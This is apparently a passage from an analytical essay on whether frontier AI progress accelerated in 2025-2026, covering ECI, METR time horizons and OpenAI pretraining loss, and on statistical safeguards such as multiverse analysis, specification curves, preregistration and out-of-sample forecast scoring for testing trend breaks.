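| Anthropic, November | The same index, including internal models | About ten | October 2025, chosen after the fact | 1.9x |
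| OpenAI, November | Pretraining loss of 13 models | A handful | February 2026, by best fit | 7.1x |
| Google DeepMind, October | Internal capability index | None | None | Steady |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in those two months on Anthropic's own version of ECI. Outsiders who converted the result to Epoch AI's scale got about 161 points, which was on the existing trend.

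Both conclusions came from the same Anthropic data. Mythos was far above the trend for Anthropic's earlier models but close to the trend for the best models from any company, because Anthropic had been behind on this index. A company catching up with the leaders improves faster than they do, even if the industry's pace stays the same. Todd adds that Anthropic set its scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch AI did, so the converted score was probably slightly too high.

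Mythos made six months of progress in two months, which at 15 points a year puts it about five points above the old trend. That is nearly four times the typical deviation from trend in Epoch AI's record series, so ordinary scatter is an unlikely explanation. But one model isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a change in slope. A year later, the index would still be five points above the old trend if there had been a one-off jump, and about 35 points above it if the pace had tripled.

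Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, with Anthropic perhaps catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reported a bigger leap and calculated that, if the new pace continued, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time would double every one or two months, compared with three or four before. That projection based its rate on a single data point, and Epoch AI's record scores in fact continued in a nearly straight line to June 2026.

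### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November there were enough new models to estimate a slope. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other versions of the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration, but a different choice of method could almost remove it. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

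METR's review began ten months after October 2025, so the break date was not fixed in advance. The later models are also not all independent. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that two internal models have the same dates as public ones, and infers that each pair shares a base model. A base model that happened to turn out well would then count twice.

dprkay also redrew METR's graph with other sets of models and other curves. Allowing a jump at Mythos lowered the slope increase from 1.9 to 1.63 times. Leaving out the Mythos models and fitting the smaller Opus line by itself gave a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Those two lines would soon cross, so at least one of them can't continue.

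METR's other caveats are that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks, that its earlier growth was comparatively slow, and that the index scores may not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined work. METR thought AI probably caused about 80% of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the material METR considered most informative. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, which weakens the case for a slope change driven by compute but not the case for a single unusually large training run.

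*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, offers an explanation that doesn't require a new acceleration across the industry. In this account, the 2024 speed-up in ECI came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no change that year, but their slope doubled similarly in late 2025, even in the public index. Each company accelerated once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and then led the frontier. If so, Anthropic's later break doesn't show that coding agents had started to speed up AI research. But similar rises in slope don't establish a common cause, and there are few data points for each company.

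Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and greater organisational investment. That explanation may be correct, but like the explanations for Mythos, it came after the score was known. The steady index is evidence against a large, sustained acceleration at Google DeepMind up to October, but it can't rule out a modest one, which would take several more models to detect.

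### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest reported change in 2026 was in a different kind of series, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI measured all of the models on the same held-out sample of its own code.

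*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the loss data. The best fit puts the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

By these lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in more than three years before the bend and by about 0.1 in the next eight months. The factor of seven is less certain than the direction of the change, because it comes from dividing by a slope close to zero. If the later slope is 0.156, the ratio is four with an earlier slope of 0.039 and about ten with one of 0.016. METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on the fit, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*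 (2026).

Much therefore depends on why the earlier trend was so flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 in 2026. If the series included only OpenAI's best result up to each date, it would fall faster before 2026, and the later acceleration would look smaller.

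thezvi also raises a possible measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new units contain more text on average, each is harder to predict, and loss per unit rises even if the model is equally good. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress before 2026. It couldn't explain the steep fall afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, which thezvi doubted, though OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small.

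Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of 19 openly available models on code, web text and other material. The three losses correlated strongly, and using one instead of another barely changed how loss related to ECI. This makes the objection less likely to matter, but OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

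In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that METR should have started from a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems and applied the accumulated improvements using computing capacity that was already available. The loss would then drop quickly for a while before returning to a slower trend. A handful of models from less than a year is too little data to distinguish that from a lasting change in slope.

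Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR saw a faster fall in 2026 in this curve too, but that it was less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their slopes aren't directly comparable.

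Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. This is consistent with the late-2025 change at Anthropic, because the overall frontier can keep its pace while one company catches up. The loss figures could also still be right, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can raise capability without changing the loss. In Ivanov's data, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, about half the pace of the best open models. METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have shifted between these two sources of progress. The 2024 acceleration has the opposite pattern, with a break in ECI while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved.

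### Benchmarks near their ceiling

A benchmark that has become too easy can hide an acceleration. On the logistic curve behind ECI, a capability gain that raises a score from 50% to 67% would raise a score of 95% to only 97.5%, which is one more correct answer on a 40-question benchmark. If one question has a wrong answer key, the score stops at 97.5% however good the models become.

Near the upper limit of the test tasks, luck can also look like an acceleration. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and the longest task in its set takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than any of them and must be estimated by extending the fitted curve.

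Suppose a model completes 14 of 20 tasks that each take 30 hours, and that every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. The model's 50% horizon is then about 80 hours. One more success would raise it to 107 hours. At METR's recent estimate of a 131-day doubling time, that difference equals eight weeks of progress. Todd estimated a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos and suggested watching the 80% horizon instead, which he expected to be about six hours, well within the range of the tasks.

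Longer tasks would extend the range, but people have to attempt them to establish how long they take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in these human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. But it couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and understate recent progress.

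The scale may also be uneven well below the ceiling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would look fast up to about 30 minutes and then seem to slow down.

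ECI avoids some of these problems by adding harder benchmarks, but new benchmarks introduce a different error. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have yet done well on them. The first model to do well could then receive a capability score that is too high, and the score would fall once other models' results came in. An analyst who tested for a break in the meantime could mistake that temporary error for an acceleration.

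## Ways to limit the effect of analysis choices

An analyst who can't tell which of many reasonable analyses is right can run them all and report how much the results differ. Alternatively, the analyst can choose one analysis before the data exist. Both approaches limit the effect of choices made after seeing the data, but both still require judgement.

### Multiverse analysis

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed listing every reasonable way to turn the raw observations into a data set and running the same test on each version. They tried this on research by Durante and colleagues on fertility, religion and voting. They identified five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and took most of the alternatives from other papers by the same researchers. In the first of the two studies, the options gave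 180 combinations, of which 120 contained choices that were consistent with each other.

Durante and colleagues had reported that fertility affected single women's religiosity differently from that of women in relationships (p = 0.012). Only 7 of the 120 data sets (6%) gave a p-value below 0.05, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce on average.

A multiverse can also show which choice matters. In the second study, 49% of 210 data sets gave a significant result for social attitudes, and the outcome depended mostly on how the researchers classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant if these women counted as single and not significant if they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues concluded that the researchers needed a clearer question and that more statistics could not replace it.

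### Specification curves and the joint test

A specification curve sorts the estimates from all the specifications by size and shows which choices produced each one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a test of all the results together. Their main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, of which 1,704 gave estimates in the predicted direction, and 37 of those estimates were statistically significant.

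They shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times to remove any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications each time to see what results chance alone would produce.

| Summary of the curve | Real data | p-value from shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 extra deaths | 0.46 |
| Specifications in the predicted direction | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.16 |
| Significant in the predicted direction | 37 of 1,728 | 0.85 |

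Agreement among 99% of the specifications is weaker evidence than it sounds, because shuffled data fairly often produced agreement that strong. The specifications share the same hurricanes, so a chance pattern affects nearly all of them. By contrast, in an experiment on job applications, 85 of 90 specifications showed that employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names significantly less often, and fewer than 1 in 500 shuffles matched that. A later version of the method replaced the count of directions with the average Z-value, according to the tutorial *Specification Curve Analysis*.

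To test for a trend break, the analyst has to generate artificial series that keep rising at an unchanged rate, because the null hypothesis is only that the trend didn't change. Shuffling the AI models' release dates would not work, because it would remove the upward trend entirely.

### Who decides what is reasonable

The list of specifications is itself an analysis choice. An analyst can make a break look robust by adding twenty minor variations that all show it, or hide it by adding weak tests that would miss it. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that researchers have little guidance on which alternatives really are arbitrary. When that is uncertain, they recommend treating the whole analysis as exploratory.

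Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman give an example in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* One team ran a specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and found only a small association with well-being. A second team disagreed with some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve on the same data sets, and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

The second team had also narrowed the question. The same problem arises with AI trends because training compute, ECI and time horizons measure different things, so one can speed up while another doesn't. Combining them in one curve would make a real difference between metrics look like uncertainty about a single trend, so it is better to build a separate curve for each metric.

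Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating the share of specifications that agree as a probability. If 80% of the specifications show an acceleration, that doesn't make an acceleration 80% likely, because the share depends on how many versions of each choice the analyst included. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes having many researchers build the list of analysis options together. This makes it harder for one person to bias the list but doesn't show that the options are good.

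### METR's sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues used the time-horizon trend to forecast when AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month of work (167 hours), then tested how much that date depended on their data and methods. They resampled the tasks, the individual attempts and the AI models, multiplied the human task times by random errors, and tried ten combinations of weighting and regularisation. They ran 10,000 random perturbations for each source of variation.

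The central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the forecast about two years earlier, roughly the full width of that interval, and put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. Changing the success rate from 50% to 80% hardly affected the trend, with the doubling time going from 207 days to 204.

Kwa and colleagues also tried other curves, other groups of human testers and a version without the hardest research tasks, and found the results largely robust. But they ran these checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis and used them to help choose the final method. This is sensible, but a method chosen partly on the basis of such checks will tend to pass them. They say most of their uncertainty is about future changes in the trend and whether the tasks resemble real work, which the analysis leaves out.

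Using only tasks that METR had kept private seemed to matter much more. An outsider who had written one of the tasks soon reran the analysis this way in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a discussion on LessWrong. The forecast moved to mid-2039, or to mid-2032 without models older than GPT-4o. Dropping the tasks whose human times METR had estimated rather than measured barely changed the date. Megan Kinniment of METR replied that it wasn't clear exactly what the later dates referred to, and added that METR was more confident in some kind of exponential trend than in the precise doubling time.

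METR returned to the question in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Using only private tasks usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, far less than the outsider's result suggests. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
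| Use only private tasks | 40% lower |
| Correct for errors in human task times | Perhaps 25% to 40% lower |
| Use another success curve | Up to about 35% lower |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Roughly 10% to 15% lower |

METR considers the correction for errors in task times very uncertain. It also found that choosing different tasks could matter more than any of these changes, often shifting the results by a factor of two in either direction.

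Most of the changes lower the newest models' horizons and affect older ones less, so they flatten the end of the trend, where people look for an acceleration. Fithian puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. Joining that point to Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 141 days. Lowering only Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% lengthens the doubling time to 157 days, a modest change because the correction is spread over almost three years. In a series covering one year, the same correction would lengthen a doubling time of 141 days to 197.

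### Simulating the whole procedure

The joint test for hurricanes has an equivalent for trend breaks. Critical values for a searched break date come from simulation, and this test extends the simulation to every other choice the analyst made. In each simulated series without a break, the computer selects the record-setting models, searches for a break date, tries every specification and keeps the smallest p-value. The corrected p-value is the share of simulated series whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the smallest from the real data.

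The simulation is less conservative than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for how similar the specifications are. In the earlier example of 160 specifications, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, a threshold of about 0.0065 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, compared with 0.0003 under Bonferroni.

The simulation can only repeat choices that somebody wrote down. If an analyst looked at four graphs and pursued the most interesting one, the program has to include all four metrics and a rule for "most interesting". The result also depends on assumptions about the errors. Data from 17 or 18 models are too few to estimate reliably how strongly errors persist from one release to the next, so it is worth running the simulation with several levels of correlation. For a claimed break in 2026, the artificial series also has to include the 2024 acceleration or start after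 it.

### Leaving out one model at a time

A simpler check is to remove each model in turn and refit the line. For an ordinary trend line, the effect on the slope is

change in slope = (tᵢ − t̄)·dᵢ / Σ(t − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the model's release date, t̄ is the average date, and dᵢ is the model's distance from a line fitted to all the others. Suppose records arrive every two months and the newest one is two points above the line through the rest. In a series of 18 records it raises the slope by 0.2 points a year. In a series of five it raises the slope by 2.4.

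To test a record series without a particular model, the analyst should remove that model from the full list and then identify the records again, since models it had beaten may now qualify. Removing one model at a time can miss a pair of outliers, because each keeps the fitted line in place when the other is removed. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are an obvious pair to remove together.

A break may be real even if it disappears when the newest model is removed, as the bend in METR's series does without Claude Opus 4.5. But the evidence for it then depends on a single measurement, and readers should know that.

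### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before the data are available. For a trend break, the plan would name the metric, the models to include, the form of the break and the threshold for accepting it. The p-value then has its usual meaning, because the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

Nobody can preregister a test on scores that are already public. A plan written in December 2026 can provide a clean test only on models released later, and even then its author shouldn't have seen a company's internal scores. A plan can also fail if the benchmarks become too easy or the index changes its method, because the analyst then has to make new choices after seeing the data.

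Steegen and colleagues note that an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when made in advance, and that a preregistered result may depend on it just as much. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the entire specification curve, which protects against choosing specifications by their results and still shows whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

### Scoring forecasts on later data

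Researchers can test a claimed increase in the pace of progress on models released after the analysis. If the pace really rose, the trend line with the break should predict the new models' scores better than the line without it. Searching the old data for a break date cannot affect those scores.

Epoch AI made this kind of comparison in its 2024 study of training compute. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year predicts 1 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, and 5x predicts 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same growth rates also gave close predictions for Gemini Ultra nine months later.

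But this check was only partly out of sample, because the data behind the 4x to 5x range included both models. The growth rates from data up to June 2020 imply about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, nearly a ninefold range. Even the higher rate, for frontier models, isn't quite what a forecaster would have calculated in 2020, because Epoch AI adopted its top-ten definition of the frontier later. The close match therefore shows that 4x to 5x describes the period well, but not that anyone could have picked that rate beforehand.

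The time-horizon data allow a cleaner test. Kwa and colleagues used no model newer than the spring of 2025, when o3 came out with a horizon of 110 minutes. Growing from there at their long-run doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have reached 3 hours 51 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November. At their 2024 doubling time of 143 days, it would have reached 5 hours 23 minutes. METR's first measurement was 4 hours 49 minutes. The faster trend came closer, but errors are often a factor of two in either direction, so one model isn't enough to determine which trend was right.

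To combine several models, an analyst can use a logarithmic score, which rewards a forecast for giving high probability to what happened. If both forecasts assume normal errors with the same standard deviation σ, each new model changes the log-odds in favour of the break by

(e₀² − e₁²) / 2σ²

where e₀ is its distance from the old line and e₁ its distance from the new one. Suppose a model lands 3 points from the old line and 0.5 from the new one. With σ at 1.3 points, the typical scatter in recent ECI records, that multiplies the odds of a break by 13. With σ at 2.6 points, it multiplies them by only 1.9. The forecaster therefore has to state σ in advance too. Adding up the scores also treats the models' errors as independent, which exaggerates the evidence when several models share a base.

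### A protocol for a claimed change in 2026

Suppose someone claims that ECI growth changed in 2026. Almost any result is compatible with an unspecified change, so the claim first needs a specific size, for example that the pace rose from 14 points a year to 21 and stayed there. An analyst could then publish the following plan on 1 January 2027, before any of that year's models come out.

| Choice | Fixed in advance |
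|---|---|
| Metric | The public ECI, as published on 31 March 2028 |
| Model set | Public models released from January 2027 that set an overall record |
| Sample size | The first six such models |
| Form of break | A new line that can start above or below the old one |
| Main result | The slope of the new line, with a 95% interval |
| Assumed errors | 1.3 points, with half of each error carrying over to the next model |

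If the six records arrive two months apart, the margin of error for the slope is about ±4.3 points a year, compared with ±3.7 if the errors were independent. A slope above 18.3 would be evidence against the old pace of 14, and one below 16.7 would be evidence against the claimed pace of 21. A slope between those cut-offs would be consistent with both paces. Before publishing the plan, the analyst should check the cut-offs by simulating the whole procedure, because selecting only record-setters could shift them.

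The new line's level also matters. If its slope is close to 14 but all six models lie about five points above the old line, the likely explanation is a one-off jump in 2026, and the claim of a lasting faster pace has failed.

The analyst would then vary the choices that the main test holds fixed, using the older data together with the new:

- start the old trend in September 2024 or January 2025
- use record-setters or the main numbered releases from the leading companies
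- allow only a bend, or a bend and a jump
- place the break on 1 January 2026 or search for the best date in that year
- use all benchmarks, or only those that existed when the plan was published

These choices make 32 specifications. The report should show all 32 estimates, their median, and a joint p-value computed from artificial series in which growth didn't change in 2026. It should also give the result with each model left out in turn and the forecast scores of the 14-point and 21-point lines.

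A slope above 18.3 would be much less convincing if removing one model brought it back to 14, or if it appeared only when the index included new benchmarks. The claim would also lose support if the 14-point line had the better forecast score. Six records may take more than a year to arrive, and a long wait would itself be evidence against faster growth. The plan should therefore set a final date and specify what the analyst will conclude if fewer than six have arrived by then. It should also specify whether an undecided result will lead to a second test with more models, and set the thresholds for both tests together. Otherwise the analyst could keep adding models until the slope passed the threshold.
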